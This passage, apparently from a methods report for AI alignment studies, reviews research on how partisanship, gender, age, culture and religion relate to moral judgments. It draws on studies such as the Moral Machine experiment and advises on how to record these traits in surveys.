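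Strong liberals and strong conservatives gave different weight to care, authority and loyalty, as moral foundations theory predicts. But these differences explained very little of the variation in judgments, and people at opposite political extremes ranked the 74 concrete acts in a similar order. The political extremes agreed much less when Blumenau and Lauderdale used the same format to have another 2,321 Americans compare pairs of MFQ items, which describe abstract principles.

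Partisans may still disagree on other dilemmas or when asked for verdicts. The descriptions deliberately left out overtly political content, so they exclude issues such as abortion, flag burning and same-sex marriage, where Haidt sees a link between disgust and political division. The respondents also compared acts without saying whether each was acceptable. Two groups could both rank leaving the dog outside as worst, lying about days off as next and refusing to pay a brother's tuition as least bad. If one group calls all three wrong and the other condemns only the treatment of the dog, they disagree on two of the three acts despite identical rankings. An alignment study that collects verdicts could therefore find a larger gap than this experiment suggests.

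Having to choose between principles doesn't always shrink political differences either. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research by Costa and Moreira, who argue that the relative importance people give to moral values reveals more about their ideology than the absolute strength of each value. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, a 2024 study, compares the two measures in about 700 people. When respondents had to trade foundations off against each other, conservatism's correlation with fairness strengthened from −0.30 to −0.47, its correlation with care stayed at −0.24, and its correlation with authority weakened from 0.50 to 0.39. The agreement in Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment is therefore more likely due to the concrete cases than to the act of choosing.

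In an alignment study, the choice of topics can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose partisans differ by 60 percentage points on political issues and by 5 on everyday dilemmas. A test with 10 political issues and 90 everyday dilemmas would show an average difference of 10.5 points, while a test with 50 of each would show 32.5. Researchers should report the two kinds separately, as with easy and divisive cases, and should not use results from a forum about family quarrels to draw conclusions about views on abortion.

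### Recording party, ideology and vote

Vote differs from both party attachment and ideology because it is a choice among the options available on one day. A voter with conservative views and no party might have chosen a left-wing candidate because the alternative was corrupt. Vote data also leave out everyone who did not vote or was not eligible, a group that may include many recent immigrants.

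A study of partisanship should use party attachment as its main variable. In the United States, a researcher can ask whether people think of themselves as Republican, Democrat, independent or something else, and then ask independents whether they lean toward a party. Leaners should remain identifiable in the data, because moving them in or out of the party groups may change the gap between those groups. Ideology is better for comparison with the moral foundations literature, and vote choice is better for questions about an electorate.

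Ideology questions written for Americans often don't work in other countries. Young reports that people in many countries associate conservatism with the left and liberalism with the right, most clearly in Latvia and other formerly communist countries. A translated scale from "liberal" to "conservative" could therefore reverse some respondents' positions. A scale from left to right is more familiar in much of Europe, but Castilla-Estévez notes that "left" and "right" also have different connotations in the former Soviet bloc. In Taiwan, relations with China are an important political division, and in the Philippines people often divide over particular leaders rather than ideas.

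Researchers disagree about whether moral results differ between left–right and liberal–conservative scales. Kivikangas and colleagues found that care was more closely tied to left–right scales and purity to liberal–conservative ones. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two kinds of scale outside the United States. Both compared samples that may have differed in many other ways, so neither finding is conclusive. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to treat the two scales as different measures.

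A single scale of either kind also combines economic and social views. Castilla-Estévez reports that Kivikangas and colleagues found loyalty, authority and purity to be more closely related to social than to economic conservatism. Someone who wants high taxes and strict sexual morality may end up in the middle of the scale, beside people with moderate views on both.

Outside a two-party system, a short set of questions can cover most of this:

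1. Is there a party you feel closer to than the others? If so, which one, and how close do you feel? The options should include every party of any size, "another party" and "none".
2. Where would you place yourself from 0 (left) to 10 (right)? Then ask separately about economic matters, such as taxes and welfare, and social ones, such as family and religion.
3. Which party did you vote for in the last national election? Name the election, and include "did not vote" and "was not eligible".
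4. Where do you stand on the main local division, such as relations with a neighboring country or support for a particular leader?
5. How interested are you in politics?

*Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* is a model for this approach, relating moral foundations to left–right position, preferences among parties and their leaders, and views on issues such as tax and immigration. For studies that do need vote choice, *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) is a precedent for using it across many party systems.

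Multiparty data can include few supporters of some parties. If only 30 respondents support a party, the 95% margin of error on the share who call an act acceptable can reach 18 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a party with 400. Researchers can recruit more supporters of small parties or combine similar parties, but they should choose the combinations before seeing the verdicts. Combining parties by left–right position alone could group those with opposite views on religion or family. The data file should keep each respondent's original party answer so that others can try a different grouping.

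Political questions should normally come after the dilemmas. If politics can shape the moral views people state, asking about party first may prompt them to answer as party members. With the dilemmas first, they could affect the political answers, but this is the smaller worry because political attitudes were stable in the panels.

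## What age and gender predict and how to record them

### Women and men

Modern research on gender and morality grew out of a dispute about moral reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that reasoning develops in stages toward abstract principles of justice. Carol Gilligan objected that he had studied mostly male subjects. EBSCO's *Gender and Morality* summarizes her alternative as an "ethics of care", centered on relationships and responsibilities. In the tuition dilemma, someone who reasons from justice might ask whether the brother has any right to the money, while someone who reasons from care might ask how the refusal will affect the family.

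Two meta-analyses found gender differences in how people reason about moral issues and how readily they notice them, but neither examined the verdicts people reach. *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) found small differences in the directions Gilligan's theory suggests. Women used care reasoning more, by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning more, by 0.19. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) pooled 19 studies and found that women noticed moral issues more readily, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations.

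Sacrificial dilemmas provide better evidence on verdicts. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalyzed 40 studies with 6,100 participants using process dissociation, which separates aversion to causing harm from concern for outcomes. Men had a stronger overall preference for utilitarian answers, mostly because women's aversion to causing harm was 0.57 standard deviations stronger. Men's concern for outcomes was only 0.10 standard deviations stronger. Friesdorf and colleagues conclude that women and men differ in their emotional response to harm rather than in how they evaluate outcomes. Some of the difference in harm aversion could be a general reluctance to act, because process dissociation does not separate the two.

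*Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) provides the widest evidence on moral principles. In a sample of 336,691 people, women scored higher than men on care, fairness and purity, while differences in loyalty and authority were negligible on average and varied greatly between cultures. The pattern largely held in a separate sample of 11,969 people in 19 countries. In both samples, the differences were larger in individualist and gender-equal societies, so an American gender gap does not reliably predict the gap elsewhere. Some of the variation between countries could also come from the original MFQ questionnaire, which has repeatedly failed tests of measurement invariance.

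*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) lists the sizes of these differences but doesn't name the unit. The table below treats them as standard deviations and adds the overlap between women's and men's scores, calculated the same way as for ideology.

| Measure | Source | Higher group | Difference | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care reasoning | Jaffee and Hyde | Women | 0.28 | 89% |
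| Justice reasoning | Jaffee and Hyde | Men | 0.19 | 92% |
| Aversion to causing harm | Friesdorf and colleagues | Women | 0.57 | 78% |
| Concern for outcomes | Friesdorf and colleagues | Men | 0.10 | 96% |
| Care foundation, 67 countries | Atari, Lai and Dehghani | Women | 0.45 | 82% |
| Care foundation, 19 countries | Atari, Lai and Dehghani | Women | 0.27 | 89% |
| Fairness foundation, 67 countries | Atari, Lai and Dehghani | Women | 0.17 | 93% |
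| Purity foundation, 67 countries | Atari, Lai and Dehghani | Women | 0.20 | 92% |

The larger of the two care differences comes from visitors to YourMorals.org, the website whose volunteers also showed unusually large political differences.

Subtracting the overlap from 100% gives a rough ceiling for the gap between women and men that an alignment study might find. A difference of 0.57 can put them at most 22 percentage points apart on any one dilemma, if everyone condemns an act once their own level of the trait passes the same threshold. For the foundations in the table, the ceiling ranges from 7 to 18 points. The gap will be smaller where nearly everyone agrees or where the trait is only one of several influences on the verdict.

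The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has produced less consistent results. Zakharin and Bates analyzed answers from about 2,500 people in the United States and Britain. Women scored higher on care and equality, and men on proportionality, loyalty and authority, all by about a third of a standard deviation or less. Purity showed no gender difference. Zakharin and Bates suggest that purity scores on the original MFQ had reflected women's greater sensitivity to disgust, since the MFQ-2 drops the items about disgust. But their table of earlier studies shows that when the creators of the MFQ-2 used the new items, women scored slightly higher on purity and there was almost no gender difference in care.

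When people describe themselves in questionnaires, their answers may also reflect the traits they value. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026) examines how much people in 67 countries value being moral. PsyPost's *How culture and age shape the way people view their own morality* reports that 46,490 adults rated the importance of nine traits, including being caring, fair and honest, and that women valued these traits more than men did. A woman who gives herself a high score for care may therefore be describing who she wants to be as well as how she usually makes moral judgments. This problem affects judgments of other people's conduct less.

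### Younger and older adults

Most studies of sacrificial dilemmas find that older adults are less willing to harm one person to save several. *Age Differences in Moral Judgment* (McNair, Okan and colleagues, 2019) compared Americans aged 18–25 with Americans aged 55 and over in two experiments of about 300 people each. Participants read 26 life-and-death dilemmas in the first experiment and eight dilemmas in the second, four of which involved lesser harms such as losing money or being embarrassed. Older participants accepted fewer of the proposed actions in both experiments, by the equivalent of about 0.5 and 0.35 standard deviations respectively. Because the study compared only the two ends of the age range, these figures exaggerate how much age matters in a whole population.

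The age difference also depended on which question was asked. Participants said whether they would perform the action and then rated how morally acceptable it was. Older adults rated the action less acceptable in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second. Alignment studies usually ask about acceptability, where the age difference was less consistent than it was for willingness to act.

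McNair and colleagues found that older participants felt worse while deciding, and that this partly accounted for their answers. Cho and Gutchess (2025) found a different explanation in *Age-related Differences in Moral Decision-making*, which used process dissociation to compare 65 younger and 63 older adults. The older group showed less concern for outcomes, a difference statistically accounted for by working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind). The groups did not differ in aversion to causing harm. With so few participants, the 95% margin of error on a group difference is about 0.35 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest difference in aversion to harm.

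If Cho and Gutchess are right, women and older adults both reject sacrifice more often, but for different reasons. A hypothetical example shows why a study should include congruent dilemmas. As before, U is concern for outcomes and D is aversion to causing harm.

| Group | U | D | Reject harm, incongruent | Reject harm, congruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
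| More averse to harm | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35% | 85% |
| Less concerned with outcomes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 35% | 65% |

The last two groups give the same verdicts on the usual sacrificial dilemmas but differ by 20 points when the harm has no good justification. A model could therefore match both groups on a standard test but only one of them on those other cases.

Not every study finds that older adults are more opposed to sacrifice. Huang, Faul and colleagues (2021) found this difference only when one choice was immediately compelling. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* compared four age groups totaling 204 people and found that opposition to harming the innocent person was generally highest among younger adults and lower in the age groups on either side of them. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* likewise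 found that adolescents were more willing than adults to sacrifice one person. Even where age predicts verdicts, the relationship may be weak. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* cites a study of trolley problems in which age explained only 1.4% of the variation.

Researchers have also asked whether older people give more weight to outcomes and less to intentions than younger people do. Suppose the writer refuses to pay the tuition, expecting the brother to get a loan, but the brother can't get one and loses his place. Someone who gives more weight to outcomes will judge the writer more harshly. *Moral Judgment in Old Age* (Margoni, Geipel and Hadjichristidis, 2018) found that people aged 63–90 relied less on intentions and more on outcomes than people aged 21–39 when they judged harmful acts, but not when they judged helpful ones. *Intent-Based Moral Judgment in Old Age* (Margoni,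 Cho and Gutchess, 2023) did not find this difference in a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. Its 73 younger and 79 older participants had similar levels of education.

There is better support for the narrower claim that older adults judge accidental harm more severely than younger adults do. *Age-Related Differences in Moral Judgment* (Margoni, Geipel and colleagues, 2023) reports two further studies in which adults over 75 did so. The older participants more often thought the person had been negligent, and participants who thought this also tended to believe the accident had been likely. The two groups may therefore have applied the same standard to different estimates of the risk. Researchers can check this by asking respondents how foreseeable the harm was.

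The evidence on age and moral foundations is mixed too. In *Age and Moral Foundations*, Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón (2021) pooled 239 samples and found correlations with age from −0.02 to 0.08, which they describe as null or not relevant. Zakharin and Bates found a stronger relationship using the MFQ-2. Scores on the "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality in their analysis) had a combined correlation with age of about 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Britain. Support for equality fell with age, and care stayed level.

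Zakharin and Bates estimate that an 80-year-old would score 0.78 standard deviations higher on the binding foundations than an 18-year-old. This estimate assumes a straight-line trend across all 62 years, although the average participant was about 40 and few can have been close to 80. Between the ages of 25 and 65, the same trend gives a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, which means the two ages' scores would overlap by 80%. Care scores stayed flat with age, but this is also hard to interpret because the average was already about 4 out of 5 and many people were near the maximum, which left little room for an increase. *Adult Age, Moral Foundations, and Moral Stereotyping* found higher care and fairness scores among older adults in both of its experiments, but higher scores on the binding foundations in only one.

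### Aging, generation and period

Older and younger survey respondents may make different moral judgments because people change as they get older (an age effect) or because each generation grew up in different conditions (a cohort effect). Events and social change can also shift everyone's judgments at once (a period effect). These three effects are hard to separate because a person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age. The table shows the birth years of people interviewed in two surveys, assuming they had already had their birthday that year.

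| Survey year | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | born 1976 | born 1956 | born 1936 |
| 2026 | born 1996 | born 1976 | born 1956 |

Every comparison in the table changes two of three variables: age, birth year and survey year. Reading across a row changes age and birth year. Reading down a column changes birth year and survey year. People born in 1976 are 20 years older in the second survey than in the first, so following them changes age and survey year.

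More surveys do not remove the problem. Suppose each influence is a steady trend:

judgment = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Each available comparison then measures a combination of two trends:

- people of different ages in one survey: a − c
- people of the same age in different surveys: p + c
- the same people followed over time: a + p

Adding the first two lines gives the third, so there are only two independent pieces of information about three unknowns.

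Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, made three comparisons of support for utilitarian sacrifice. In one survey, older people supported it less than younger people did. People who judged the same dilemmas again after eight years showed no overall change. A more recent sample supported sacrifice more than an earlier sample matched by age. Hannikainen and colleagues conclude that younger generations increasingly accept utilitarian sacrifice.

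The conclusion is plausible, but a different mixture of trends would produce the same results. Suppose support falls one point for each year of age within a survey, stays level in the panel, and rises one point a year among people of the same age. A cohort effect alone would produce this pattern (a = 0, p = 0, c = 1). So would aging that lowers support one point a year and social change that raises it by the same amount (a = −1, p = 1, c = 0). The cohort explanation is simpler because it doesn't need two trends to cancel out, but researchers who prefer it should still say they are assuming no steady period effect. For the moral foundations, Zakharin and Bates acknowledge that they can't distinguish maturation from generation with single surveys.

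An alignment study can report how far a model's judgments are from those of people over 60 without knowing why older and younger people differ. The reason affects how long the result will hold, though. If the difference is generational, today's 50-year-olds will keep their present judgments as they enter the older group, and the gap between that group and the model will change even if the model does not. Period effects also complicate studies that use old forum posts. A model released in 2026 may differ from people who commented in 2016 partly because opinion has changed since then, so researchers should record the date of each verdict.

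### Recording age

A survey should ask for year of birth or age in years, not an age band, because researchers can create bands later but can't recover exact ages from them. If ages follow a bell curve, splitting people at the median into "younger" and "older" reduces a correlation by about 20%, for example from 0.26 to 0.21. The full date of birth adds little and makes people easier to identify.

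The analysis should allow for a nonlinear relationship with age, since opposition to sacrifice may peak in early adulthood rather than rise steadily. For the same reason, comparing only students with retirees is risky. It makes a difference easier to detect but provides no data on the ages in between.

If privacy rules or a panel company require age bands, a reasonable set is 18–24, ten-year bands from 25 to 74, and 75 and over. A top band of "55 and over" would combine people in their late fifties with those over 75, who judged accidents more severely. Researchers may need to recruit people over 75 separately, because online panels often have few of them. If exact ages would make some respondents identifiable, the published data can use wider bands than the analysis did.

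### Recording sex and gender

Sex refers to biological characteristics and gender to a person's identity and social role, but research on moral judgment often treats the two as interchangeable. Atari, Lai and Dehghani write about sex differences, Friesdorf and colleagues write about gender differences, and Zakharin and Bates use both words for the same variable. These studies compare people who identified themselves as male or female on a form, so their results can't show whether biology or upbringing explains any difference between the two groups.

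For most alignment studies, gender is the more useful trait, and one question is enough:

"Which of these best describes you? Woman / Man / Non-binary / I use another term (please write it in) / Prefer not to say"

A study that needs to identify transgender respondents can ask what sex was recorded at birth and then what the person's gender is now. Some studies also need recorded sex to weight their sample to a census that counts people by sex. Without such a purpose, asking about recorded sex would collect sensitive information that the study won't use. Whichever version researchers choose, they should keep its exact wording with the data and place it after the dilemmas, as with the political questions.

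General samples will rarely include enough non-binary people for a separate analysis. In Zakharin and Bates's British sample, 7 of 1,659 participants were recorded as neither male nor female. With only seven people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage can be as large as 37 points. Keeping it within 10 points requires 96 people, and at the British sample's rate of 7 in 1,659, a study would need about 23,000 participants to include that many.

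Non-binary respondents should count in the pooled gap, and the report should state how many there were. Assigning them to the women's or men's group would contradict their answers, and dropping them would leave a pooled figure that doesn't describe everyone surveyed. Combining them with people who preferred not to answer would also be a mistake, because those people's gender is unknown. If non-binary people's judgments are part of the research question, the study should deliberately recruit more of them, then weight their responses to their population share when calculating the pooled gap. Researchers can also combine data from several studies if the studies used the same dilemmas and compatible questions.

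### Separating age and gender from education and politics

Age groups often differ in other ways that affect moral judgment. In the second experiment by McNair and colleagues, the older participants were more religious and more right-leaning than the younger ones, and more of them had degrees (60% versus 43%). The age difference in accepted actions remained after the researchers adjusted for these factors. In their fullest model, which also adjusted for emotional reactions and decision-making style, women accepted about 0.8 fewer of the eight actions than men.

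Politics alone could create an age gap in unadjusted results. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives accept an act, regardless of age. If 70% of younger judges and 30% of older judges are liberal, 54% of the younger group will accept it and 46% of the older group. The eight-point gap correctly describes the two age groups, but age has no effect within either political group. Researchers should report age gaps, like partisan gaps, both before and after adjustment. For age, they should adjust for education and politics. For dilemmas about families, such as the tuition case, they should also ask whether respondents have children.

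Adjustment assumes that a difference is about the same size in every subgroup, which may be wrong. In Young's result for care, for example, the political difference came from men, and an analysis that gave one effect for gender and another for politics would miss this. Estimating an interaction addresses the problem by measuring how much the gender difference changes between liberals and conservatives.

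Interactions require large samples. With 1,000 people divided equally by gender and politics, the 95% margin of error on the gender difference is about 6 percentage points. The margin on the interaction between the two is about 12 points, and halving it would take 4,000 people. Researchers should therefore choose one or two interactions in advance, with a reason for each, and treat any others they find as ideas to test on new data.

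## What culture and religion predict and how to record them

Culture and religion are the two attributes that Russo and colleagues considered inaccessible for forum users. Most evidence on how these attributes relate to moral judgment comes from comparisons between countries. Country is easy to record, but it is a rough substitute for culture and a worse one for religion.

### The Moral Machine experiment

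The best-known comparison is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to its website, launched in 2016, saw a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups and chose what the car should do. In one case, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the man, woman and boy inside the car.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested the potential victims' species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each feature. The dilemmas also varied at random in whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

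By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices. The researchers estimated each visitor's country from the IP address. Visitors could also answer a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. The analysis of these traits covers 492,921 people, about one visitor in five.

Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age, the AMCE (the effect measure for conjoint experiments) was 0.49, so visitors saved the younger group about 75% of the time. They moderately preferred saving pedestrians who were crossing legally, had weaker preferences for saving fit people and women, and had very weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

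Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster combines countries such as Japan and Taiwan with mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

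The preferences for saving young and high-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had stronger preferences for saving women and fit people, and a weaker preference for saving people over pets. These differences are relative because the researchers standardized each preference before grouping the countries, so a country can be far below average on saving the young and still favor them over the old.

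The further a country's values were from those of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the further its respondents' choices tended to be from American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). Respondents in individualistic countries gave more weight to the number of lives, and those in countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These correlations between countries may not hold between individuals in the same country.

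None of the six surveyed traits reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favored saving women, women more strongly. Awad and colleagues describe the effects of individual traits as too small to matter much for policy, with gender and religiosity the most notable. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared opposing groups on all nine preferences together and found the largest differences for age and gender, and little difference between conservatives and progressives. The two rankings are compatible because Awad and colleagues adjusted each trait for the others and Kim and colleagues did not.

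### Volunteers and forced choices

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and they were mostly college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Only 27% of those who gave their demographics were women. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the worldwide results mainly describe the countries with the most respondents.

Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the population on age, gender, income and education, and the direction and order of almost all the effects stayed the same. This is reassuring about those traits, but weighting can't correct for an interest in self-driving cars or for anything else the survey didn't record. Reweighting the American sample also doesn't show that samples from different countries were comparable. If the site attracted a small, wealthy minority in one country and a broad range of people in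 another, some of the difference between the countries could come from who took part.

The cases were also artificial because they assumed that the car could identify everyone exactly and predict with certainty who would die. Inside Science reports that the researchers accepted that driverless cars would seldom face such choices, but argued that the cars would constantly shift risk from some people to others.

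A more serious objection is that visitors had to favor one group. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain answered similar questions. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% would save women over men. In a separate group that could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

The Moral Machine researchers replied that the equality option was more attractive because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection in a second study, in which the option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to save people who were obeying the law.

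The reply also presented data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still favored the young, but the most common setting for gender, fitness and status was equal treatment. For status, this contradicted the visitors' choices in the dilemmas. The slider data are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and that starting position could have influenced the final setting.

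The role of age remains in dispute, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and elderly people treated equally. A forced choice shows which group people favor when they must pick one, but not whether they think either should be favored. If a study's dilemmas allow for equal treatment, both the human respondents and the model should be offered that option.

### Trolley problems around the world

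The Moral Machine site also offered three classic dilemmas in which one death would save five people from a runaway trolley. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, the man has to push someone in front of the trolley.

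*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 people. Respondents in every country accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. Acceptance averaged 81%, 72% and 51% respectively, but varied considerably between countries. A model could therefore rank the three cases in the same order and still differ greatly from a given country's acceptance rates.

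Awad and colleagues suggest that the shared order comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* argues that they provide no evidence for this. The order could also come from a norm, shared across cultures, against using force on a bystander.

Acceptance of sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. One explanation is that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace. One of the researchers said in a release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link. The sample is even narrower than the main Moral Machine sample. Of those who answered the survey, 75% were men and 75% were under 32.

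The results also show the risk of using one country to represent a region. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to accept sacrifice, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern countries, so comparing only these three would exaggerate the difference between East and West. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* likewise warns against generalizing from Russia, which shares some features of Eastern collectivism, to China or Japan.

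Bago and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to test why pushing a person in front of a trolley seems worse than diverting the trolley. Participants in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all found a sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force. In earlier American research, force had mattered more when the victim's death was a means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. The new study found strong evidence for this interaction in the West but inconclusive evidence elsewhere. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, was 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East, below the minimum of 10 the researchers required.

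Inconclusive evidence does not show that the effect is absent. The researchers excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, many because they already knew the trolley problem. This left 690 people in the South instead of the planned 1,800. When the researchers included the people who knew the problem, the Southern evidence became strong, but the Eastern evidence remained inconclusive.

Small-scale societies don't all differ from industrialized ones in the same direction. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a study in which Indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua preferred utilitarian answers less than Canadians did, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua accepted such answers at high rates.

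### Intentions and cooperation

Trolley problems always involve deliberate acts. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared how much it matters in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones whether a harm was deliberate. Participants judged stories about theft, violence, forbidden food and the poisoning of a water supply. In one version of the poisoning story, a man knows the substance is poisonous, and in another he believes it is safe.

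People in Los Angeles almost completely excused reasonable mistakes, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some, they judged someone who poisoned others by mistake to be nearly or exactly as bad as someone who did it deliberately. Barrett and colleagues suggest that industrialized societies' emphasis on intentions may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than an inherent feature of moral judgment.

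Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting another man, including self-defense, so it would be wrong to conclude that some cultures ignore intentions altogether. Societies varied in how much weight they gave to intentions, but differences in how they judged particular scenarios accounted for about twice as much variation.

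Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar pattern in Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings disaster even if the couple don't know they are related. As Barrett and Saxe recount, the same people clearly distinguish killing a neighbor's chicken by accident from killing it on purpose. Researchers who used only one kind of wrongdoing in a study could therefore mistake a local rule about that act for a general feature of the culture.

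Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement in anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' possessions. According to Whitehouse's summary, quoted in Vridar's *Universals of morality without god* (2024), the researchers found 962 moral judgments of such behavior, and 961 were positive. The exception, from a Micronesian island, concerned open theft.

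In a 2018 article for ProSocial World, Curry concludes that a core of moral principles is universal. The evidence supports this for broad principles, but people who share a principle can still disagree about a case, as in the forum replies about the brother's tuition. Written accounts of a society's norms also don't show how many of its members disagree.

These studies find the most agreement on the most general questions. People approve of cooperation nearly everywhere and rank the trolley cases in the same order, but they differ over how often a sacrifice is acceptable and which mistakes are excusable. An alignment study collects verdicts on specific acts, so its results are likely to differ across cultures even if the underlying principles are universal.

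The setting of a story can also make groups' judgments differ. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people condemned wrongs less severely when they happened far away or long ago, or when a local authority approved of them. If respondents in Kenya and Canada both judge a story set in Toronto, the Kenyans may be more lenient because the events are distant. Researchers can give each group local names and places while keeping the rest of the story the same, and the model should judge every version.

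### Religion as three variables

Denomination is the religion, or branch of one, that a person belongs to. Religiosity is how religious they feel, and practice is what they do, such as praying or attending services. A person may identify as Catholic because of family history but never go to mass, while someone with no denomination may pray every day. A study that records only denomination will group the first person with devout Catholics and the second with atheists.

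The Moral Machine survey provides effect sizes for religiosity, although their units are unclear. The published paper gives the effects as percentages, such as 0.09% for saving people over pets. But the regressions predict the probability of a choice, and Awad and colleagues describe all the effects as "below 0.1", so 0.09 is more likely to mean 9 percentage points. The table uses that reading and includes the further figures from their accepted manuscript. Its last column compares people one standard deviation above average in religiosity with people one standard deviation below.

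| Choice | Change per standard deviation of religiosity | More religious minus less religious |
|---|---|---|
| Save people over pets | +9 points | +18 points |
| Save legal over illegal crossers | −8 points | −16 points |
| Save pedestrians over passengers | +6 points | +12 points |
| Save fit over less fit people | −6 points | −12 points |

If this reading is right, an alignment study should not ignore religiosity, even though it reversed none of the preferences, but if the published percentages are literally correct, the effects are negligible. Either way, the estimates come from self-selected visitors. Survey respondents in the trolley study averaged only 25 on a religiosity scale from 0 to 100, so probably few of them were highly religious.

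The Moral Machine's clusters show little about denomination. Catholic countries appear in both the Western and Southern clusters, and mainly Muslim countries share a cluster with Japan. Even in mainly Muslim Indonesia, a respondent may be Christian. More direct evidence comes from Europe, where Wightman and colleagues found that agreement with language models varied more between denominations than between the categories of any other social trait they examined. They suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may partly explain this. A large religious gap on those questions would not imply a similar gap on the tuition dilemma.

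Denomination is closely tied to country. If most Protestants in a sample live in Sweden and most Orthodox Christians live in Bulgaria, a difference between the denominations may really be a difference between the countries. Researchers should compare denominations within countries where possible, and check whether any difference remains after adjusting for religiosity and practice.

### Do people vary more within countries or between them?

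Wightman and colleagues summarize a dispute over how much nations matter for people's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) argue that nations are powerful cultural units and have a stronger effect than demographic divisions within countries or religions shared across them.

Both claims can be true. For example, country could explain 12% of the variation in a value and religion 5%. Country would then matter more than religion, as Akaliyski and colleagues would expect, but 88% of the variation would still be within countries, as Fischer and Schwartz would expect.

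Some variation within countries is also measurement error, since people misread questions or answer carelessly. National averages cancel much of this error. If country explains 12% of the variation in recorded scores and random error makes up 40%, country explains 12/60, or 20%, of the other 60%, which is real variation. Country therefore matters more than the raw figure suggests, but most of the real variation is still within countries.

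Wightman and colleagues' own results show that the answer depends on the questions asked. Across their full set of value questions, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely individuals agreed with a model, about as much as 15 social traits together. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers more abstract values, country explained much less than those traits for six of the ten models. These figures describe variation in agreement with models rather than in people's values, so they bear on the dispute only indirectly.

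When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have a similar mix of social traits, the spread between countries barely changed, so it did not simply reflect who lives in each country. The two kinds of information are therefore complementary, and a study that can record both should do so. Even together, country and social traits left more than half of the variation unexplained.

### What nationality alone leaves out

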